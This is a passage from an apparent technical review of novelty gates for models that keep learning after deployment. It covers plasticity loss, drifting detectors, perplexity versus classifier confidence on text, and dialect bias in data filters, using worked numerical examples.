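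The second is that a gate can make a gradual change abrupt. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most research on plasticity switches suddenly from one task to the next. They compared sudden switches with gradual ones in four settings, two with images and two with text. In one, each new task scrambled the pixels in a different order, and the gradual version blended the old and new images:

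x = (1 − a) x_old + a x_new,

with a rising in small steps from 0 to 1. Another setting kept the images and assigned new random labels, fading out the old labels before bringing in the new. Plasticity loss depended strongly on how abrupt the change was, and gradual change reduced it substantially.

Their explanation is that training settles at the bottom of a basin in the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If the data changes a little, the basin moves a little, so the parameters are still inside it and can follow it. Liu and Mou prove this for losses that are smooth and curve upwards around the minimum, provided each change is small enough and the learner gets close to each minimum before the next change.

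Suppose the roadside camera has a single parameter whose best value is 0 on clear days and 10 in the thickest fog, with a basin that extends 3 units on either side of the best value. If fog thickens over the autumn and moves the best value by 2 at a time, the camera can follow it all the way. If the gate instead blocks all fog until an operator notices in January and loosens the threshold, the parameter is still at 0 when the best value is 10, and training may settle in a worse basin on the way. The harm then comes from missing the intermediate images, even if each of them would have taught the camera very little. Liu and Mou used labelled data and had no gate, so applying their work to gates is an inference.

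The closest experiment on test-time adaptation is in *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It used ImageNet photographs whose corruptions changed smoothly over streams of up to 7.5 million images. One copy of EATA ran without interruption, while another was reset to its original parameters at intervals. The reset copy lost accuracy immediately after each reset but soon recovered and overtook the uninterrupted copy, and the gap widened over time. In one example without resets, accuracy dropped sharply after about 60,000 steps.

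The method used EATA's entropy test throughout, and every image belonged to a known class, so the filter didn't prevent the decline and new content can't have caused it. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that build up when a model trains on its own predictions. But they don't vary how much the filter blocks, so we can't tell from their results whether a stricter or looser filter would have helped.

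They also measure plasticity by accuracy, which makes two problems hard to separate. A model may do badly because it has learned wrong answers that it could still unlearn, or because it has become less able to learn anything. A reset fixes either problem, provided the operator has kept the original parameters. But resets at random moments did no better than none. Wang, Li and colleagues track how often the model's predictions for the same test images change, and reset when that rate begins to rise after an initial fall. They blend the current parameters with the original ones so that the model keeps some of what it has learned.

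None of these experiments links false blocks to a lasting loss of plasticity. To test for a link, researchers could run three copies of one model on the same stream, one with no gate, one with a strict gate, and one that skips as many images as the strict gate blocks, but at random. After a long run, they would give all three the same labelled photographs of fog and compare how quickly each learned. If the strictly gated copy learned more slowly than the one that skipped images at random, the difference would come from which images the gate blocked, since both copies had trained on the same number.

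## Does the gate stay accurate as the learner and the world change?

A gate that sorts images well when installed can become less accurate as traffic and weather change. It can also become less accurate as the network changes, because most gates compute their scores from the network's features. A designer can keep the gate fixed, so that it judges every image against the original training data, or let it change with the learner.

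### A gate whose centre moves

Suppose a gate reduces each image to one number, x, and admits the image if x lies within 3 of a centre, c. The centre starts at 0, where the clear-day vehicles are. Whenever the gate admits an image, the centre moves a tenth of the way towards it:

c ← c + 0.1(x − c).

Now suppose fog thickens over the autumn and moves the vehicles by 0.2 with each image. When an image is a distance d from the centre, the update reduces that distance to 0.9d, and the next image is 0.2 further away. The distance stops growing when d = 0.9d + 0.2, which gives d = 2. This is within the limit of 3, so the gate admits every image. A gate with its centre fixed at 0 would block every vehicle from the 16th image on, and the camera would miss the intermediate images that may help a network follow a gradual change.

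But the moving gate follows a gradual change of content just as easily, because its rule doesn't limit how much the inputs can change in total. Suppose electric mopeds slowly replace the motorcycles, then electric bikes replace the mopeds, and then ordinary bicycles replace the electric bikes. If each image again differs from the last by 0.2, the distance still settles at 2, and the gate eventually admits bicycles, which are not among the camera's four categories.

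A sudden change has the opposite effect. If a new lens moves every vehicle from 0 to 4, the gate blocks the first image, so the centre stays where it is and the gate blocks every later vehicle too. The same can happen when conditions return to normal. After 100 images of thickening fog, the centre is at about 18. If the fog lifts overnight, the clear-day vehicles are back at 0 and the gate blocks them all.

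With a drift of v per image and an update rate of r, the distance settles at v/r. This gate can follow drift of up to 0.3 per image but not faster drift, whether fog or bicycles cause it. It tests how fast the inputs change, which is a poor guide to whether their content is new. Real images vary more than these, so a few deer, or a few vehicles seen through the new lens, might land within 3 of the old centre and gradually pull it towards the rest of their group.

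### Moving the threshold instead

He and Sick (2021), in *CLeaR*, move the threshold rather than the centre. Their networks predict quantities instead of categories, and after each update they set

threshold = α × (average error that remains after training),

where α is a fixed factor. Suppose α is 2 and an update lowers the average error from 0.10 to 0.05. The threshold then falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and an input with an error of 0.15 changes from familiar to new.

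CLeaR uses its detector to find material worth learning, so a threshold that is too low makes the network relearn what it already knows. In an update gate, the same mistake would cause false blocks. False admissions could also make the learner fit its data less well, which would raise the remaining error and the threshold with it, so the gate would let in still more new content.

Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, search for a threshold using only the known classes. They try candidate values in order and use leave-one-out cross-validation, which treats each known class in turn as if it were new. They report better total accuracy on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. An operator could repeat this search after every update without any photographs of deer. But if all the training photographs show clear days,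 the search only finds a value that separates motorcycles from vans in clear weather, and it can't show how much fog changes a van's novelty score.

### How learning changes the scores

Even if the road stayed the same, the learner's own updates could make the gate less accurate. Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Continual Novelty Detection*, using small photographs from 200 TinyImageNet categories. A network learned from labelled images in ten stages, with 20 new categories in each. After each of the first nine stages, the researchers tested how well detectors separated images of the categories learned so far from images of categories still to come. Of the familiar images, they counted only those that the network still labelled correctly.

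The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence for three training methods. Plain fine-tuning does nothing to prevent forgetting. MAS penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier categories, and LwF trains the network to keep giving its earlier answers.

| Training | All known categories, stage 1 | All known categories, stage 9 | Earlier categories, stage 9 | Newest categories, stage 9 |
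|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.2% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 80.1% |
| MAS | 84.2% | 74.4% | 75.7% | 74.0% |
| LwF | 82.9% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

(These networks have a separate output layer for each stage. The figure for all categories compares scores across those layers, so it can be lower than both of the figures beside it.)

Forgetting doesn't explain the whole decline, because by stage 9 the network also has more categories to recognise and the remaining unknown ones are different. Comparing only the stage 9 rows avoids this problem. At that stage, preventing forgetting raised the AUROC by 12 to 14 points for earlier categories but lowered it by 3 to 6 points for the newest ones. The gate is therefore subject to the same trade-off between stability and plasticity as the learner.

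Separate output layers also require someone to tell the network which stage each image belongs to, and nobody would do that for a roadside camera. When the network had one shared output layer and could retrain on 25 stored images per category, softmax's AUROC for earlier categories still fell from 81.8% after the second stage to 74.6% after the ninth.

Detectors that store statistics have an additional problem, because updates to the network can make those statistics inaccurate. Suppose the average van has a feature value of 5 when the gate records it, and later updates change that value to 8. An average van is now 3 away from the stored average, even though vans haven't changed. Aljundi and colleagues note that the Mahalanobis detector's averages for earlier categories can go out of date in this way. On TinyImageNet, that detector performed poorly throughout, falling from 57.1% to 52.5%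 with fine-tuning.

In a sequence of eight different image collections, the Mahalanobis detector dropped much further, from 95.9% at the sixth stage to 15.0% at the seventh. The network had just learned letters, and the only unknown content left was house numbers, which look similar. Stale averages can't be the only cause, because the AUROC was 30.1% for the letters, whose averages were fresh. Softmax reached 81.2% at the same stage.

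One remedy is to use reference points that change with the network. Aljundi and colleagues compared each image with the network's current class weights. Their better version of this raised the average AUROC over the stages from 71.0% to 72.8% with fine-tuning, but lowered it from 77.9% to 76.5% with one of the methods that share an output layer.

These tests all added new categories but never showed old categories in new weather, so they cover only one of the two kinds of change a gate has to handle.

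### Forgotten content looks new

Aljundi and colleagues also looked at images that the network had once labelled correctly and now got wrong. These images belong to classes the network has been taught, so a gate that goes by class label should admit them, but softmax confidence barely separated them from images of unknown categories. With MAS on TinyImageNet, even the best threshold gave an error of 48.6%, when guessing gives 50%. Separating forgotten images from remembered ones gave an error of only 18.9%. A gate that relied on these scores would therefore treat most forgotten images like new content.

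If updates in fog make the camera worse at recognising vans on clear days, its confidence in those vans falls and the gate starts to block them. Without labels, blocking these images is safer, because entropy minimisation would reinforce the wrong answer. But a person could also label these images to repair the damage, and they are lost unless the operator stores them.

Forgotten images were easier to distinguish from unknown ones when the unknown images came from a different collection. In the eight-collection sequence with MAS, ODIN separated the two with an error of 2.1%.

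### Testing a group of images at once

Storing images instead of averages avoids stale statistics, because the current network can process the stored images again. *H2ST* (Liu, Zhao and Guo, 2025) builds a detector on this idea. For each task already learned, it tests whether a small classifier can distinguish stored images of that task from incoming ones, using features from the current network. If the classifier does no better than chance, the incoming images probably belong to that task. Otherwise, H2ST checks the next task, and it flags an image as new only if it matches none of the learned tasks.

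The test needs a rule for deciding when the classifier does no better than chance. Suppose it uses the latest 50 incoming images and 50 stored ones, and the classifier labels 60 of the 100 correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 49.7% to 69.7%, which includes the chance level of 50%, so the image counts as familiar. With 61 correct, the interval starts at 50.7% and the task rejects the image. Someone has to choose the number of images and the confidence level, even though Liu and colleagues call the method threshold-free.

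Liu and colleagues tested H2ST on seven image collections, each divided into five or ten tasks. They measured detection with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections (100% is perfect). H2ST averaged 86.5% with one continual-learning method and 89.1% with another, while the next best detector reached 64.5% and 65.9%. The simple score-based detectors stayed below 57%, even with thresholds tuned using the true labels.

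The order of the stream helps H2ST considerably. In the main tests on the smaller collections, each task first appeared as a run of 6,000 new images and then returned as familiar content in two runs of 2,000. When the researchers shortened the new run to 2,000 and lengthened each familiar run to 4,000, the F1 score on CIFAR-100 fell from 87.1% to 52.9%.

The gate would do worse with a camera that sees one deer among 49 vehicles. Recognising the deer would add at most one correct answer out of 100, so the test would pass and the gate would admit the deer.

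H2ST also builds on a test that other researchers designed to detect covariate shift. If the network's features for foggy vans differ from those for stored clear-day vans, the classifier will learn the difference and H2ST will flag the foggy vans. H2ST is therefore good at detecting change, but an update gate must also identify what changed.

### Learning from the gate's own decisions

A detector that updates itself usually has to treat its earlier decisions as correct. In *incDFM*, Rios, Ahuja and colleagues measured how much this reduces detection accuracy. Their learner starts with two known classes, then receives unlabelled images from old classes mixed with one new class at a time. The detector flags the images it classifies as new and afterwards treats them as familiar. The table compares average AUROC when detectors update on the images they flagged and when they update on the images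 that really were new.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, own choices | CIFAR-10, correct choices | CIFAR-100, own choices | CIFAR-100, correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 66.6% | 73.8% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| ODIN | 81.6% | 87.3% | 56.0% | 69.5% |
| DFM | 74.0% | 83.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| incDFM | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.9% | 96.1% |

Softmax lost more than 21 points on CIFAR-100 by learning from its own mistakes, while incDFM lost almost nothing. Its features come from a frozen network, so they never move. For each old class it stores a compact description of the features and measures how badly that description reproduces an incoming image. It picks the images with the largest errors, fits a description of the new class to them, and ranks the remaining images by

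(error under the old descriptions) / (λ × error under the new description),

where λ is a fixed weight. It then picks a few more and repeats. DFM, the version that picks all its images in one step, does much worse.

But Rios and colleagues assume that the known classes do not shift significantly, which removes the problem an update gate has to solve. Suppose foggy vans and deer arrive together, with errors of 8 and 5 under the old descriptions. incDFM would select the foggy vans first and fit the new class to them. If the errors under that new description are 1 for other foggy vans and 5 for deer, and λ is 1, the vans now score 8 and the deer 1. Each round would reinforce the detector's mistake of treating a van in fog as a new kind of object. Its excellent results therefore can't be generalized to a road with changing weather.

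Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Continual Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also let a detector learn from its own labels, but from far fewer images. In their tests on CIFAR, each of five rounds added 100 unlabelled images, ten of them new. The early version of their detector scores an image by

(distance from familiar images) − λ × (distance from images flagged as new),

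with λ close to zero until it has flagged enough images to trust them. As flagged images accumulate, a trained classifier gradually takes over. The detector also relabels all the stored images in every round, so an early mistake need not be permanent, unlike in the moving-centre example.

This detector had an average AUROC of 90.1% over the rounds on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3% for a fixed detector based on Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 77.7% and 63.1%. Updating was still risky, because three of the other methods that used the unlabelled images scored between 56.0% and 68.3% on CIFAR-10, well below the fixed detector.

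Here, too, the familiar images follow the training distribution. Suppose a foggy van is at a distance of 4 from the familiar images and 6 from the flagged ones, and λ is 0.5. Its novelty score is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. If the detector then wrongly flags several similar vans, the distance from flagged images might fall to 1, which raises the score to 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. A gate built this way could learn to reject foggy images as well as to recognise deer.

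### Practising on earlier changes

*Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, by Wu, Lu and colleagues, studies the case where the familiar content itself changes. Their method, MOL, uses meta-learning, which trains a model so that it can adapt quickly later. During this training, MOL trains the model on sequences of gradually changing images. In use, the main feature extractor stays fixed, and MOL updates two smaller parts of the network with 100 unlabelled images at each step. MOL also generates artificial outliers near the edges of the known classes and trains the classifier to give them a high novelty score.

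In the CIFAR tests, the severity of each corruption rose from one to five and then fell before the next began. MOL was trained on some corruptions, while others, including fog and frost, appeared only in the test. The new and familiar content had the same corruptions. MOL was compared with the energy detector, with and without a simpler form of adaptation.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
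|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no adaptation | 38.5% | 57.1% | 27.8% | 54.7% |
| Energy, simple adaptation | 52.9% | 62.9% | 41.4% | 60.8% |
| MOL | 64.1% | 70.6% | 57.4% | 66.3% |

Adapting clearly helps both the classifier and the detector here. But with a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, MOL would still admit 86% of the new ones on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. Adaptation also hurt detection in one case. On handwritten digits that were rotated progressively further, simple adaptation lowered the energy score's AUROC from 95.1% to 93.8%. MOL reached an AUROC of 97.7% on the digits but labelled only 35.6% of the familiar ones correctly, so most of the images it rightly admitted would have been unsafe for entropy minimisation.

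The 100 images that MOL adapts on at each step all show familiar content, so images of anything new, such as the deer, have already been removed. That is what the gate is supposed to do. Checking by hand may be manageable for a new lens, because the crew could confirm that 100 photographs show vehicles without sorting them by type. If fog changed the conditions from hour to hour, the crew would have to check the images at every step.

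### A frozen copy or the current model?

A gate can take its scores from a frozen copy of the original model, as UniEnt does, or from the current model, as H2ST does. The choice affects familiar and new content differently.

| Image | Gate using a frozen copy | Gate using the current model |
|---|---|---|
| A foggy van that the learner has come to recognise | May still block it | Admits it |
| A deer similar to one that slipped through | Scores it as before | Becomes more likely to admit it |
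| A clear-day van that the learner has forgotten | Admits it, although the learner may misread it | May block it |

The risk in the second row can appear after a single update. In the two-class model from the earlier entropy example, suppose the gate admits any image the model labels with at least 80% confidence. A deer that the model labels a van with 82% confidence gets through, and one update on it raises the shared shift b by 0.224. This raises the model's van score for a second deer from 78% to 82%, so the gate admits it too. If a frozen copy of the model had done the scoring, the second deer would have stayed at 78% and the gate would have blocked it.

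In test-time adaptation experiments, either the updated or the unadapted model can give the gate better scores. On CIFAR-10-C, a model adapted with TENT was worse than the unadapted copy at telling house numbers from familiar images. On ImageNet-C, DOCO, which scores images with its current prompt, did much better than the unadapted model. Updating the model helps the gate when it removes the effect of the weather, but harms the gate when it makes the model more confident about everything.

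Using both models can limit the damage. The wisdom-of-crowds filter of Lee and colleagues does this by comparing the current model's confidence with the original's. They tested it on a long stream that combined both kinds of shift, made up of 50 rounds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and TENT's error on familiar images hardly rose with the filter. Because the original model was frozen, the learner's mistakes could not change the filter's reference. But the same 15 corruptions came back in every round, so the stream did not keep drifting away from its starting point, unlike the vehicles in the moving-centre example.

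## Does the distinction hold for dialect, accent and new topics?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, but many systems that could keep learning after deployment work with language. For these systems, the gate should admit a familiar request in an unfamiliar dialect but block an unfamiliar subject, even if it is in standard prose. Suppose a housing association runs an assistant that takes repair requests by text message. Most tenants write "the sink is blocked". A tenant who writes in Scots might write "the sink is chokit", which means the same thing. Another tenant writes "the visa has expired", which has nothing to do with repairs.

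### One number for two kinds of surprise

A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. (Real models work with tokens, which can be parts of words, but whole words are enough here.) Perplexity summarises how badly the model predicts a text of T words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

The table uses made-up probabilities from a model trained on repair requests.

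| Phrase | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The sink is blocked | 0.2, 0.05, 0.5, 0.2 | 5.6 |
| The sink is chokit | 0.2, 0.05, 0.5, 0.0002 | 31.6 |
| The visa has expired | 0.2, 0.00005, 0.5, 0.2 | 31.6 |

The four probabilities for the first phrase multiply to 0.001, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.001, or about 5.6. This is equivalent to choosing each word from 5.6 equally likely options. The Scots word and the visa raise the perplexity by the same amount, so no perplexity threshold can separate the two messages. Identifying the word that caused the rise doesn't show whether the dialect or the topic changed, because Scots also has its own nouns, such as "jawbox" for a sink.

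The effect on perplexity depends on how much of the message changes. If one word in forty becomes a thousand times less likely, perplexity rises only from 5.6 to 6.7, but if ten do, it rises to 31.6. A perplexity gate may therefore miss a single dialect word in a long message but block a tenant who writes in dialect throughout.

Researchers often use perplexity as a stand-in for distance from the training text, which is rarely public. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) supports this by showing that a statement's perplexity under OLMo, an open language model, correlates strongly with how often short runs of its words occur in Dolma, a large collection of training text. But these counts measure how common the wording is, and either dialect or a new subject can make wording rare.

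### Perplexity against classifier confidence

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared perplexity with the confidence of a classifier. They divide the features of a text into semantic features φ_s, which depend on the label, and background features φ_b, which don't. In a film review, "best" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background one. If the two are independent, then

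p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b), while p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y).

A language model's score should change with both background and semantic features, because the model estimates p(x), which depends on both. A classifier estimates p(y | x), which doesn't depend on the background features, so in theory its confidence changes only with the semantic ones.

For each of 14 pairs of datasets, Arora and colleagues trained a small language model (GPT-2) and a classifier (RoBERTa) on one dataset. They then measured how well GPT-2's perplexity and RoBERTa's softmax confidence detected text from the other. Two pairs introduced new classes and 12 changed mainly the background. The table gives the AUROC for six pairs. In the last two rows, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

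| Familiar text | Other text | Main change | Perplexity | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on 5 topics | News on 36 other topics | New classes | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 4 classes | Entries from 10 other classes | New classes | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
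| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Background | 96.7% | 75.6% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% |

Across all 12 background pairs, perplexity averaged 87.9% and softmax 67.4%. Perplexity was higher in every pair except the last one in the table.

Perplexity's results suit a system that should report anything unusual, but an update gate needs nearly the opposite: high figures in the first two rows and figures near 50% in the others. Perplexity rates a business review as more novel than an SST-2 film review in 98.7% of pairs. Yet the classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% for film reviews. When a classifier performs this well, Arora and colleagues suggest adapting to the new domain instead of trying to detect it.

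Softmax is the better choice for a gate that has class labels, but two pairs are weak evidence that it works well on new classes. It was also more sensitive to the background than the theory predicts. When Arora and colleagues switched to a larger classifier, softmax became much better at telling IMDB reviews from Yelp reviews. They suspect that larger models learn some background features.

"Background" in these tests covers subject matter as well as style. A restaurant review is familiar content for a classifier that only separates praise from complaints, but new content for an assistant that should discuss only films. As with the cat and the dog classifier, someone has to state the task. This is harder for a chat assistant, which has no list of classes to start from.

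Perplexity can also fall when the text becomes stranger. One test altered sentence pairs by adding the phrase "and true is true" five times. Perplexity detected the altered pairs with an AUROC of only 19.6%, because repetition is easy for language models to predict. A repetitive message on a new subject could therefore get past a perplexity gate.

### Dividing by a general model

A second language model can help to separate rare wording from a new subject. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested this with Llama 2 and Mistral, which are far larger than GPT-2. They score a text by the ratio

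S(x) = p_general(x) / p_tuned(x),

where the tuned model is a copy of the general one after further training on the familiar text. A high ratio counts as a sign of new content. Anything that makes a text equally unlikely under both models cancels out, much as SEM tries to cancel the appearance of an image. The next table adds made-up values for a general model to the earlier phrases.

| Phrase | General model | Tuned model | Ratio |
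|---|---|---|---|
| The sink is blocked | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.001 |
| The sink is chokit | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| The visa has expired | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

The gate needs this order, which depends on "chokit" making the phrase a thousand times less likely under both models. If the general model had been trained on more Scots and gave the phrase a probability of 10⁻⁷, the ratio would rise to 0.1, a hundred times that of the standard request. So a general model that predicts the dialect well can make the gate worse, unless the tuned model keeps that ability.

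The ratio did well on new subjects. One test used SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant, with weather questions and restaurant bookings as the new content. With the smaller Llama model, the ratio had an AUROC of 99.3%, compared with 91.2% for the likelihood under a single model. On CLINC150, which has 150 familiar kinds of request, the figures were 91.7% and 82.1%. The single-model likelihood can fail badly because it doesn't correct for text length. When the familiar texts were long newsgroup posts and the new ones were short film reviews, its AUROC was 0.8%, while the ratio's was 100%.

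None of these tests varies the dialect. The closest is a test on text-message spam, which often contains deliberate misspellings. The ratio scored 86.6% on it and the single-model likelihood 96.0%. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method assumes new content is ordinary human language, which misspelt spam is not. A misspelling, like a Scots word, can be unlikely under both models. The ratio cancels out that shared unlikelihood, which would help a Scots tenant but may also make spam harder to detect.

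The ratio also works poorly on short questions. For a model tuned on mathematics, the ratio of the question alone ranked general questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, above mathematical ones in only 21.4% of pairs. The ratio of the tuned model's answer did so in 63.8%, and its results ranged from 61% to 99% across the six pairings in the main comparison. A gate for a chat assistant may therefore need the model's answer before it can decide whether the model should learn from the question.

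### Whose writing gets blocked?

The clearest evidence of false blocks in language comes from filters used to choose training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages with 156 billion tokens. C4's developers had removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without this filter. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets to classify each page by variety of English.

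| Variety of English | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The varieties describe how the pages are worded, not who wrote them, and a model trained on tweets may misjudge longer documents. Even so, the gap between 42% and 6.2% is large. The list also removed many pages that its makers did not mean to exclude. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups dealt with medicine, science and law.

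African American English is rare in C4 mainly for reasons other than the word list. It makes up 0.07% of the final pages, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before the list was applied. Similarly, a gate can keep a dialect from becoming rarer among the admitted inputs, but it can't make up for a lack of messages in that dialect.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues studied a filter that works more like an OOD detector. They rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The filter is a simple classifier that uses short runs of words to tell books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from a random sample of the web. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

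Both subject and style changed the scores. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points, and doubling the length raised it by nine. A threshold on this score can't distinguish a student who writes informally from one who writes about an unusual subject.

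The differences between schools were smaller. With the other measured factors equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored about seven points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Schools in areas with more graduates and more expensive homes also scored higher. Together these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and Gururangan and colleagues did not measure dialect.

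They also ran the filter on 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question than on the grade, though an operator might expect them to reflect how well somebody writes. Answers about advertising scored 67 points higher than answers to the baseline question, while the grade had no clear effect after controlling for the question.

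These filters ran before the models existed, so their error rates don't apply to a gate on a deployed learner. The 42% figure comes from one word list and one collection of web pages. But a gate that trains a classifier to separate old text from incoming text would work much like the GPT-3 filter, with the same risk of blocking people for how they write.

A page missing from a training set may have thousands of near equivalents, whereas the repairs assistant may have only three tenants who write in Scots. On the other hand, a large language model starts with some knowledge of many varieties of language. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that such models tolerate mild changes of wording, although their performance can drop abruptly with another language or highly specialised jargon. The gate might therefore let a mild dialect through, because it would raise a large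 model's score only slightly.

### An accent can look like a new topic

If tenants phone instead of writing, a speech recogniser must transcribe the call before the assistant can respond. In the traditional accent of south-west England, an "s" at the start of a word can sound like a "z", so the recogniser may transcribe "the sink is blocked" as "the zinc is blocked". If "zinc" is as unlikely in a repair request as "visa", the transcript has a perplexity of 31.6, even though the caller used no unusual words.

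The recogniser has made a change of conditions look like new content, and a gate that receives only the transcript can't undo this. If the gate admits the recording anyway, entropy minimisation increases the recogniser's confidence in "zinc". A gate that also receives the recogniser's second choice could detect that "sink" fits a familiar request, but it would still need evidence that the second choice is right and the first is wrong.

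This example shows how such an error could arise, but not how often it does. The experiments in this section all use written text, so they can't be used to estimate a false-block rate for accents. Differences in performance are better documented. Gururangan and colleagues cite work by Mengesha and colleagues (2021) in which dialogue systems did significantly worse with minority dialects of English. Speakers of those dialects therefore have the most to gain if the system adapts, but we can't tell from the performance gap whether a gate would allow the system to adapt.

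### Learners that look for surprise

Some learners treat a surprising text as the best one to learn from. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, propose a method called TLM that updates a model on the questions it receives, without any answers. If P(x) is the perplexity of a question, the update minimises w(x) P(x), where

w(x) = λ P(x)/P₀ if P(x) > P₀, and 0 otherwise.

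TLM sets λ to 0.1 and P₀ to e³, or about 20. "The sink is blocked", with a perplexity of 5.6, gets no weight. "The sink is chokit" and "the visa has expired" both get a weight of 0.16. TLM would therefore learn equally from the Scots request, which the gate should admit, and the visa question, which the gate should block. Reversing the rule doesn't help, because it would then reject both.

Training on a question can improve the answer because the same parameters produce both. After a small step of size η that makes the question x more likely, the log-probability of the correct answer y changes by about

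η ∇ln p(x) · ∇ln p(y | x).

The answer becomes more likely if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues found this in 98.75% of 400 batches of questions on specialist subjects. They list dialect and slang among the changes a model should adapt to, but none of their ten datasets is a dialect collection. The datasets cover specialist knowledge, general instructions and reasoning.

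The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The scores measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, and 1 is a perfect match. In the online version, the model answers questions while it is still updating.

| Subject | No updates | Updates on all questions | High-perplexity questions only | High-perplexity questions only, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
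| Geography | 0.245 | 0.319 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.322 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

Most of the gain comes from updating the model at all, and selecting the surprising questions adds little. In the offline test, the threshold excluded only 228 of 5,000 questions, so nearly all of them were kept. Online it excluded 3,486, because questions became easier for the model as it adapted. The online test is the closest to a learner in use, and its gains were much smaller in medicine and finance. Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 20% on specialist subjects, but their score for Llama 2 in finance rose from 0.238 to 0.276, an improvement of 16%.

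The same experiments give a reason not to use the camera's update rule on text. The geography score fell from 0.245 to 0.080 when TENT minimised entropy online, and to 0.101 with EATA, which skips uncertain predictions. Minimising the perplexity of the input is safer, at least on these datasets, but the improvement comes from learning specialist subjects, which a confined learner should not do. A designer who wants to keep the learner confined could check the subject first and use perplexity only to choose among the questions that pass.

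Titans, a family of models by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, uses surprise to decide what to store in a memory. The memory M is a small neural network whose weights keep changing while the model is in use. For each input x_t, the model computes a key k_t and a value v_t, and the memory tries to produce the value from the key. Its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²,

and the gradient of that error serves as the measure of surprise. The update is

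S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ and M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t.

Here θ_t controls how much the current surprise counts, η_t how much of the earlier surprise carries over, and α_t how much the memory forgets.

Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, every key is 1, θ is 0.1, η is 0.5 and nothing is forgotten. A word with a value of 1 gives a gradient of −2, so the weight rises to 0.2. A more expected word with a value of 0.1 would have raised it by only 0.02. If the memory then predicts the next word perfectly, the gradient is zero, but half of the previous step carries over and the weight still rises to 0.3. Behrouz and colleagues include this carry-over so that the memory keeps what follows a surprising moment, even if what follows is not surprising in itself.

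In Titans, a dialect word and a new subject change the memory equally if they produce the same error. Titans has no threshold, so every input with an error can change the memory. The model computes θ, η and α from the input, and could in principle learn to set θ near zero for some inputs. But it learns those settings to predict text well, which doesn't require it to separate dialect from new subjects.

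A false admission may do less lasting harm in Titans than in TLM. TLM updates a small set of added parameters, and those changes affect later answers. Titans keeps the parameters that store task knowledge fixed during use and learns in a separate memory. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, notes that what such a memory learns typically doesn't carry over once the memory is cleared. An operator who clears it after each conversation limits the damage to that conversation, but also loses anything the model learned about a tenant's dialect. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the original Titans results difficult to reproduce.

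### When the word stays the same and its meaning changes

Scots "chokit" is a new form with a familiar meaning. In other cases, familiar words mean different things in different dialects. A British tenant who reports "a leak on the first floor" means the floor above the ground floor, while an American tenant means the ground floor. Both locations are familiar categories and all the words are common, so the message has low perplexity whoever sends it.

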